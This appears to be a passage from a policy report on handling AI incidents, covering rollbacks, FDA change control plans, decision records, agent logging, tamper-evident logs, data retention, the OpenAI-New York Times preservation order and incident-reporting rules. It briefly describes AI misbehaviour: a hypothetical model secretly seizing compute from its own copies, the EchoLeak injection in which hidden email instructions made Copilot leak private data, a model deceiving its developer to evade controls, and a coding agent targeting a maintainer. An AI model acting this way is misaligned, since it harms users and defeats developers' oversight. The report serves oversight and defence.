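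The company could label each memory with the release that wrote it, then set aside everything from the faulty release. But this could remove the record of a real allergy along with the wrong dose. It would be safer for the assistant to ask the user to confirm any medical fact from that release before relying on it.

O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their scheme because most of the restrictions cannot be enforced on them. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but each user decides whether to switch.

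The older release may also be dangerous, because it may lack a security fix or share the newly discovered fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include the option to withdraw earlier versions along with the current one. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model secretly takes over computing power from other copies of itself, and the developer won't restore any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same behaviour. When no older release is acceptable, the company has to restrict or suspend the service while it repairs the current release.

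Finally, some users will already depend on the new version. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products relied on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as customers build more on them. They recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree on fallbacks beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should also allow emergency restrictions, so that developers don't restart a dangerous model to meet a promise of uninterrupted service.

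### Changes approved in advance

Medical device manufacturers may also need a regulator's permission to change their products. In the United States, they must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it several times a year.

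Congress created the predetermined change control plan for medical devices in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't sell a defective device and rely on the plan to fix it later. The FDA may also require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

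The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a particular change, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

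FDA's earlier guidance on the same plans, from December 2024, described the testing in detail. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a change fails the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out.

Comparing each update with the original version guards against a slow decline that a moving baseline can hide. If each update is allowed to lose 2%, ten updates could reduce performance by about 18%. Lonkar proposes a similar rule for agents that modify themselves. A new version must improve on the current one in at least one chosen respect, and it must not fall too far below a fixed earlier version in any protected ability. Lonkar has tested the statistics only in simulation, not on a working agent.

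These plans suit narrow, predictable changes. A manufacturer might plan to retrain scan-reading software on more images of the same kind, or to support a new model of scanner. The 2024 guidance recommended that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes. A plan to make a general assistant "more helpful" would be too vague to test. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

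An unexpected fault may need a repair that the plan doesn't cover. A manufacturer can prepare by including likely emergency measures in its submission, such as a stricter filter or a return to an earlier version, along with the tests each must pass. Otherwise its engineers may need the FDA's permission before they can install a working repair.

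## The evidence that is kept

After a rollback, people want explanations. For example, a mother whose son fell ill on the day of the faulty update might write to the company three weeks later to ask what the assistant told her, whether anyone knew that something was wrong, and why nobody stopped it sooner.

To answer her first question, the company needs the conversation and the number of the release that produced it. The second requires the readings and alerts as staff saw them at the time. The third requires a decision record, which states who decided what, when and why. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish an incident's technical context, such as user interactions and changed permissions, from its organisational context, such as safeguards, assumed risks and escalation paths. Software can store most of the technical context automatically, but the reasons for a decision are kept only if somebody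 writes them down.

### The decision record

The company could use nine fields. Here they hold two decisions about the assistant, one to leave a release running and one to withdraw the faulty update, which is release 42:

| Field | Decision to continue, 20 April | Decision to withdraw, 13 May |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Level 3 ticket: 5,341 flags in a day | Level 2 page: 5,537 flags in a day |
| Data snapshot | Clinicians read another 200 flags and confirmed 8 | A clinician had read 20 flags and confirmed 3 |
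| Versions running | Release 41, classifier 9 | Release 42, classifier 9 |
| Threshold in force | Warning above 5,323, set on 2 March | Action above 5,395, set on 2 March |
| Decider | Head of medical safety | On-call engineer, with the clinician's advice |
| Options considered | Withdraw release 41; stop answers about doses; continue | Withdraw release 42; only stop answers about doses; wait for more flags to be read |
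| Reason | The number confirmed was close to the usual 7, and a television report had prompted questions about a painkiller | Both the count and the confirmed share were high, there was no innocent explanation, and each hour of waiting would add about 17 dangerous conversations |
| Times | Alert 01:00, opened 09:10, decided 15:40 | Alert 01:00, accepted 01:12, decided 02:20 |
| Result | 5,190 flags the next day; case closed | Release 41 back for everyone at 02:50; clinicians confirmed 7 of 200 fresh flags |

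A decision to keep a system running needs a record more than a decision to withdraw it does. A withdrawal leaves traces in the deployment software, but an unrecorded decision to do nothing looks the same afterwards as a failure to notice the problem. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, for example, does not make clear who decided on 27 June that the test should continue.

The snapshot has to preserve what the decision-maker saw, because the numbers may change. Some servers deliver their logs late, so the count for the first day of release 42 might be 5,561 a week later. By the afternoon, the clinician might also have reviewed 200 flags and confirmed 19. A reviewer who saw only those later figures would overestimate what the engineer knew at 02:20, when the clinician had confirmed 3 of 20 flags. A sound release would produce at least 3 confirmed flags out of 20 about 3% of the time.

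Reviewers can then judge a decision by the evidence behind it. If release 41 had later turned out to have the same fault as release 42, the head of medical safety would still have had good grounds on 20 April to continue, because clinicians reading 200 flags from a release with that fault would confirm 8 or fewer less than 1% of the time.

For the same reason, the decider should write the reason before the result is known, and staff should add the result as a new entry rather than edit the old one. The record should include the threshold in force at the time, because somebody may change it later. When a deadline passes and the default action takes effect, the software should create the record and enter "nobody" as the decider. Sidhu and colleagues' template for incident reports marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. Decision records could do the same, since the start of a fault is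 often a guess.

### What to log about models and agents

The conversation alone may not explain a wrong answer. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant sends a pharmacy a request for 10 ml of a syrup for a child who should get 5 ml. The wrong dose might have come from the nurse's message, a retrieved document, the model or the software that fills in the form.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators need to tell such causes apart. They sort causes into system factors (such as training data or the system prompt), contextual factors (such as a misleading web page) and cognitive errors, meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Applied to the syrup request, their list looks roughly like this:

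| What to keep | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, user's messages, retrieved documents | Whether the wrong dose was already in the input |
| Model's written reasoning and its output, before and after filtering | Whether the model misread the input, or other software altered its answer |
| Release number and settings | Which changes to suspect, and how to reconstruct the event |
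| Tool calls, replies and errors | What the pharmacy actually received |
| Permissions, and how the agent got them | Whether the assistant could send requests without a nurse's approval |
| State of the tool before and after | Whether an earlier request was already waiting |
| Times and anonymous session numbers | The order of events, and which other patients to check |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs for every component by default, along with a log of changes to each model version. The logs should include actions that an agent attempted without success. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds that investigators could combine logs from several agents to trace how a malfunction spreads between them.

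EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was reported by researchers in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues, who use it as an example, could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures need different fixes. The email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning might show which happened, though written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

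The list is a proposal illustrated only with public facts, so it is unclear how often investigators would need each item. Records of tool calls and permissions seem the hardest to do without, because an agent's final message may describe an action differently from the request the tool received.

### Why a replay may differ

Running a conversation again often fails to recreate a missing answer, even if the company has the input and the old release. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. One different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

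Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the temperature and the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. These records help, but they may not be enough to reproduce an output. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. A tiny difference in rounding occasionally changes which token the software picks.

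Suppose a conversation produces a wrong dose 5% of the time. If engineers replay it 20 times, they have a 36% chance of never seeing the wrong dose, and after 60 replays the chance is still about 5%. Replays that show no error therefore can't prove that the mother is mistaken, and the company needs the stored answer. Replays are better for estimating how often a release makes a given error. For example, if release 42 gives the wrong dose in 30 of 200 replays and release 41 gives it in 2, the update is the likely cause.

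Agents are harder to replay because the web pages they read may have changed, and live tools would repeat their actions, such as sending a prescription. Engineers can instead give the agent the stored replies from its tools, but if it takes a step it didn't take in the original run, there is no stored reply for that step.

### A sampling plan

Storing a million conversations a day indefinitely would be expensive and intrusive. One compromise is to keep every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the rest. Over 30 days at the normal rate of harm, that gives:

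| | All traffic | Flagged (keep all) | Unflagged (keep 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 30,000,000 | 155,370 | 298,446 |
| Dangerous ones | 6,000 | 5,400 | about 6 |

The company stores about 1.5% of its traffic. A 1% sample of all traffic would include about 60 dangerous conversations, about 6 of which the classifier missed. Flagged conversations would not include those misses, however many the company kept.

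Each missed conversation in the sample stands for 100, so 6 of them imply an estimated 600 misses a month. The 95% interval runs from about 220 to 1,300 misses, or a miss rate of about 4% to 19%. If the company can recognise medical conversations reliably, it could keep 10% of the unflagged ones. At 50,000 such conversations a day, this would add about 150,000 stored conversations a month and raise the expected number of misses in the sample to 60. The interval would then narrow to about 460 to 770 misses a month.

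The company still has to search the sample for conversations the original classifier missed. At three minutes per conversation, reading all 298,446 would take nearly 15,000 hours. The company could instead run a newer classifier over the sample. If that classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless conversations, clinicians would have roughly a day's work reading about 150 false flags and any misses it caught. The newer classifier could still miss the same kinds of conversations as the old one. The company can also search the sample for a harm that nobody had thought of when the conversations took place.

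A 1% sample is nearly useless for helping individual victims. During the original 32-hour incident, the classifier missed about 80 dangerous conversations, and the sample would contain about one of them. The company could therefore keep everything for a short period, say 30 days, before reducing it to the flags and the sample. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation needs it, and storing logs longer for riskier uses.

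The conversation would still be stored when the mother wrote after three weeks. If she had waited six weeks, a dangerous conversation would have about a 90% chance of still being stored, almost entirely because the classifier would probably have flagged it for retention. An alert at level 1 or 2 should therefore immediately suspend the deletion of conversations from the affected release.

### Logs that show tampering

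People under investigation may want to change the record. Sidhu and colleagues recommend making unauthorised changes to logs detectable, restricting who can read the logs, and recording each access. A hash chain is a common way to make changes detectable.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before:

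*h_i = H(entry_i, h_{i−1})*

With invented, shortened hashes, the night of 13 May might look like this:

| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 Count is 5,537, limit is 5,395 | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 01:12 Engineer accepts the page | 8c1f | 27ab |
| 02:20 Engineer withdraws release 42 | 27ab | e904 |

If someone later changed 5,537 to 5,337 to hide the breach, the first entry would get a new hash, such as 51d0. The second entry would still contain the original hash, 8c1f, so anyone checking the chain would see the mismatch.

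Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry, recalculate every later hash in seconds and produce a consistent false chain. The company should therefore regularly give its latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. Once the auditor holds e904, nobody can alter or remove those three entries without detection. Entries added after that remain vulnerable until the auditor receives the next hash.

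An intact chain can still contain false entries. If a broken monitor wrongly counts 4,000 flags, the chain preserves that number. The log can also be incomplete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Proving who wrote an entry requires a digital signature, and proving when they wrote it requires a trustworthy clock. Comparing the log with an independent source, such as the pharmacy's own list of requests, is a better test of its accuracy and completeness than checking the chain.

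A chain can also make personal data hard to delete, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The company can put only a hash of each conversation in the chain and store the text elsewhere, then delete the text without affecting the chain. It should add a random secret to each text before hashing it, and delete the secret along with the text. Otherwise, someone could identify a short message by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

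### How long the EU AI Act requires records to last

The Act has separate rules for logs and for documents. They will apply only to high-risk systems, once the postponed sections take effect.

| Article | Who must act | What | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, in designing the system | Ability to record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
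| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | The same |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor how the systems operate. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Article does not specify whether logs must include prompts, tool calls or the model's reasoning.

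The six-month rule, as worded in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, lets other EU or national law set a different period, "in particular" the law on personal data. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The software company Flux Point Studios, in its guide to these rules, treats six months as a minimum and gives ten years as the period for documentation.

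A provider must keep its monitoring plan for ten years because the plan is part of the technical documentation, but it might delete its logs after six months. Investigators could then have the plan without the logs that would show whether the provider had followed it. An injury from a wrong dose can take longer than six months to come to light, so for medical advice a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should probably be longer than the minimum. A decision record doesn't fit clearly into either category, since people write it and Article 19 covers only automatic logs. Keeping it for ten years with the plan would be the cautious choice.

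### Minimisation, deletion promises and zero retention

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as they need it. Sidhu and colleagues advise against collecting health data for monitoring unless it is essential. It is essential for the assistant's medical line, because nobody can judge a child's dose without knowing the child's weight. But the company doesn't need the same detail about conversations on holiday plans.

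Many providers promise short retention. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered zero-retention agreements to approved customers, except where they had a legal duty to keep data. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that even Google's "no logging" option kept logs for 72 hours.

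Such promises benefit users. Stored conversations can leak, employees can misuse them, and people may not ask about an embarrassing symptom if they expect a company to keep the question for years. But nobody can investigate conversations that have been deleted. Even where the data existed, privacy controls slowed Anthropic's investigation of its 2025 bugs.

Under a zero-retention contract, the clinic may hold the only copy of a dangerous answer. The AI Act's duties cover the logs each party controls, so a provider that keeps no logs may have none it must preserve, though regulators might object if it gave up control to avoid the duty. The contract should therefore require the clinic to keep its own logs for an agreed period and release particular conversations when a patient is hurt. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who can get zero retention, which would also make misuse harder to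 hide.

A provider that needs exceptions to a deletion promise should state them beforehand. The assistant's company might promise to delete conversations after 30 days, except for flagged ones, a random 1%, and anything that a court or an open investigation requires it to keep.

### The ChatGPT preservation order

A court can order a company to keep data that it has promised to delete, as happened in OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times*. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, alleging that they had unlawfully used its articles to build their AI products. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would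 delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright.

OpenAI objected that the order was hard to carry out and conflicted with laws such as the GDPR. According to Dataconomy, Stein replied that OpenAI's terms of service allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons. The order covered even private chats, as Willison (2025) notes, so OpenAI had to keep chats that people unconnected to the case expected it to delete.

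The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that Wang filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and data from accounts that the newspaper had flagged. By then the parties were also disputing how much of the stored data the publishers could see. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 the court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The sample was at most about a thousandth of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs.

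Even a small sample can provide evidence about rare events. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October 2026 filing in which OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats. That rate, 1.2 per million, supports OpenAI's argument that such copying is rare. But if the sample were representative of 20 billion chats, those chats would contain about 24,000 such outputs. A sample also provides evidence only about the period it covers. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts.

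The parties then also disputed the quality of the stored data. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said it was defending users' privacy (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). On 2 November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026), and no ruling on sanctions had been reported.

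A company that had already kept a documented random sample could have offered the court an alternative to preserving everything, although the judges might have refused it. A company's software should be able to suspend deletion for particular accounts, dates or releases, so that the company can propose something narrower than suspending all deletion. The company should also practise retrieving old records, since an archive that nobody can search is of little use to either side.

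### Summaries that protect privacy

Some of the conflict disappears if the company replaces old conversations with summaries. A model could reduce each medical conversation to a few fields, such as the drug, the patient's age group, the dose per kilogram and whether the classifier flagged it, and the company would then delete the text. Daily totals reveal even less about individuals, and they are enough to maintain a baseline or recalculate a CUSUM.

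Summaries work well for questions the company anticipated. If each summary had a field for dose per kilogram, the company could search a year of summaries for overdoses even after deleting the conversations. Without that field, a summary such as "parent asks about syrup, assistant gives dose" would look the same whether the dose was 5 ml or 10 ml. Either way, the company couldn't replay the conversation, show the mother what the assistant had told her, or look for a kind of harm it discovered later. The summarising model also makes mistakes, and it may overlook the same errors as the assistant, especially if the two are versions of the same model. Before the company deletes the conversations, clinicians could check a sample of the summaries against them.

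Removing names and combining records into totals doesn't guarantee privacy either. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. A child's rare disease, age and home town may identify the family without a name. The company should therefore leave out details it doesn't need and avoid publishing totals for very small groups.

For the assistant, a schedule might be:

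| Record | Keep for |
|---|---|
| Full text of all conversations | 30 days |
| Flagged conversations and the random sample | 1 year |
| Times, release numbers, flags and tool calls, without the text | 1 year |
| Summaries and daily totals | 3 years |
| Decision records, thresholds and monitoring plans | 10 years |

The data snapshot should contain more than a list of conversation numbers, because decision records will outlast the conversations they are based on. While the text is still available, a clinician should copy the decisive lines into the record, leaving out details that identify the patient. In the syrup case, those lines would include the child's weight, the strength of the syrup and the dose the assistant gave.

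## Reporting to authorities and their power to intervene

The mother who writes about her son may also complain to a regulator, and in some cases the company would have to report the incident. Such reports are too slow to stop a fault like the one in release 42. If the company left the release running, took 15 days to report it and waited another seven for an authority to act, there would be about 8,800 extra dangerous conversations in that time. A report can still let an authority check the company's repair, or act if the company refuses to. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) lists timely corrective measures by authorities as one purpose of reporting.

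### Who must report what, and how soon

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

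Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The article also sets a maximum number of days for reporting. To meet that limit, the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

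Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", under Article 55(1)(c) as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for this reporting. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must also update the authorities at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

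California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds: loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury, theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and the kind of deception described earlier, in which a model gets around its developer's controls. New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the amended Act uses California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the agreement on the Act in December 2025, it said developers would have 72 hours to report.

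| Rule | Incident | Deadline | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
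| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
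| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
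| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose Article 73 covered the assistant, and the boy was seriously ill. On 13 May the company knew that release 42 was giving dangerous answers but didn't know of any injury, so it had no serious incident to report. When the mother's letter arrived on 2 June, the company would have had until 17 June to report. But if a clinic that used the assistant had learned of the boy's illness on 20 May, the deadline might have been 4 June, two days after the letter arrived. A provider should therefore require its deployers to pass on injury reports within a day or so.

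Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This probably doesn't forbid an emergency rollback, which is meant to protect users, but the company should still keep an untouched copy of release 42, with its prompt, filters and settings.

If the company sold a version of the assistant as a medical device, it would make most of its reports under the EU's medical device rules, which cover deaths and injuries. For such devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights.

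### Which duties apply now

The American laws are simpler. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, so developers of the most capable models must already report serious incidents. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The Commission's AI Office could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

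Published timelines differ on when Article 73 applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead give December 2027 and August 2028, the postponed dates of the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same dates for the obligations on high-risk systems in general.

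As with Article 72, the 2026 amendment did not change Article 73 but postponed the rules it depends on, so the later dates make more sense in practice. Providers will need the time, since the guidance was due in August 2025 and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft.

The assistant's provider therefore has no duty to report under Article 73 today. If it built the underlying model, and that model is among the most capable, it must report under Article 55.

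### A stress test with ten incidents

Most of these rules are so new that it is hard to tell whether they would catch the incidents that matter. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) approached the question by designing a framework of eight criteria and applying it on paper to ten incidents.

An assessor first checks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether the incident is within the framework's scope. The assessor then immediately escalates certain events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's help with a biological weapon, even if they have harmed nobody yet. For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same root cause and judges them together. The remaining criteria are the type and severity of the harm, whether it spreads across borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has revealed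 a wider weakness. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" that sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" that no international response is needed.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | It met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | The images were severe as a group |
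| ChatGPT users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate | The cases were severe as a group |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | It was a cross-border pattern with irreversible effects |
| A Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | It was a cross-border pattern with irreversible effects |
| The agent platform Moltbook exposed its database | Alert | It was a near miss |
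| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | The harm was limited, but it suggested a wider risk |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military uses were out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |

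Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear.

Ten walk-throughs can't show how often reporting rules fail. Even if the ten incidents were a random sample, five escalations would be consistent with a true escalation rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. The researchers instead chose them to cover particular kinds of risk. All ten were also publicly known, so the test excludes incidents that nobody noticed. It also has no set of trivial incidents to show how often the framework escalates something unimportant.

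The results also depend on judgement. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4, the threshold for escalation, in any single category of the severity scale. The researchers escalated both after judging the harm in aggregate. They acknowledge that assessors could disagree, and another team using the same scale might have stopped at level 3.

The researchers ran the ten incidents through their own framework, not through the AI Act or SB 53. The criticisms of those laws come mainly from comparing their wording with the incidents. This is a reasonable way to find gaps, since one realistic incident that a rule can't cover proves that a gap exists, but it is little help in estimating how much harm each gap allows.

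### Four reasons that rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current rules that can make authorities miss incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may know within hours, but any injury will happen elsewhere, perhaps months later. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury. The developer may never learn of that injury, and whoever investigates it may not know about the theft.

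The researchers would require a report before any harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. Similarly, countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads.

The criticism applies more to SB 53 and Article 3(49) than to the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including weight theft, and doesn't mention injury. But the Code also adopts the Act's definition of a serious incident, so a developer could argue that a theft without further harm doesn't qualify.

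Judging incidents one at a time is another weakness. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each might rate 2 or 3 on the five-level severity scale, while the whole set would rate 4 or 5. The Code of Practice lets signatories put several similar serious incidents in one report, but each must already be serious on its own. Similarly, a regulator that read Release 42's additional dangerous conversations separately might see several hundred small mistakes instead of one faulty update.

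The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, requires them to combine incidents that share a root cause. AI providers could do the same if they stored a release number with each conversation.

Some definitions are also too vague for a monitoring team to test. An infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" is hard to turn into an alert, because someone would first have to list the obligations, decide what breaches each one, and find a sign of each breach in the company's data. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk precisely, but its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall far below that threshold.

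DORA's thresholds are between these extremes. They include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000. A company can check most of these within a day, without proving that anyone was injured. Release 42 ran for about 27 hours, so it would exceed the duration threshold. However, the thresholds suit service interruptions better than bad advice, and a short fault that killed three people might cross none of them.

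The fourth pattern is treating a continuing harm as a discrete event. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody can say when this "incident" began or will end. These people may have had the symptoms without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure harm that the chatbot caused. If such a condition always counted as an incident, the company would be reporting permanently and the reports would soon mean little, but authorities might not hear of a real deterioration if it never counted.

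### Tolerances for continuing harms

Gomez and colleagues propose that companies report abnormal changes in a continuing harm, not its mere presence. Banks already handle fraud similarly. They expect some losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Under the proposal, AI companies would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and finally set the changes that require a report, such as a sudden spike, a sustained increase or the crossing of a fixed limit.

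The first step is necessary because companies measure different things. OpenAI counts signs of mental health emergencies, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and that share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two categories overlap, but nobody can add or compare the figures.

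At this scale, detecting a change is easier than deciding which changes matter. With a baseline of 500,000 people a week, the standard deviation would be about 700 if cases were independent, so a rise of 1%, or 5,000 people, would be about seven standard deviations. Real data would be noisier, and a new classifier could easily produce a change of that size. But choosing whether to tolerate a rise of 1%, 10% or 50% is mostly a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, and a company shouldn't make it alone.

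A tolerance based only on change also treats the existing level of harm as normal. The assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 200 conversations on an ordinary day, or 73,000 a year, and a rule about sudden increases would never require the company to report them. A company with a bad record would get a more generous baseline than a careful competitor. A better rule would combine a limit on change with an absolute limit, and have the company disclose its baseline at regular intervals. The proposal is untested for AI, and Gomez and colleagues think reliable baselines will probably need data from several developers.

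### The case for and against reporting near misses

The Code of Practice defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. It calls for near-miss data only in reports on serious incidents, when the near miss and the incident seem connected. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses separately from serious incidents.

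The main argument for reporting near misses is that they happen earlier and more often than injuries. Suppose pharmacists and parents catch 19 of every 20 potentially fatal doses that AI assistants suggest. An authority that hears only about injuries would get its first report after an average of 19 near misses. If several companies use the same faulty drug database, each might see one or two cases and treat them as isolated. An authority that received all the reports could recognise the common cause before anyone was hurt.

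Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them. A voluntary system would probably receive more reports from careful companies than from careless ones.

The reporting burden depends on how "near miss" is defined. If every dangerous answer that hurt nobody counted as a near miss, the assistant's provider would owe up to 73,000 reports a year. If it forwarded every flag to be safe, it would send about 1.9 million, nearly all of them false alarms. The authority would then face the same alert fatigue as an overloaded engineer, with less information about each case. Raw totals would also be misleading, because a company that searched harder for near misses would find more of them and look more dangerous.

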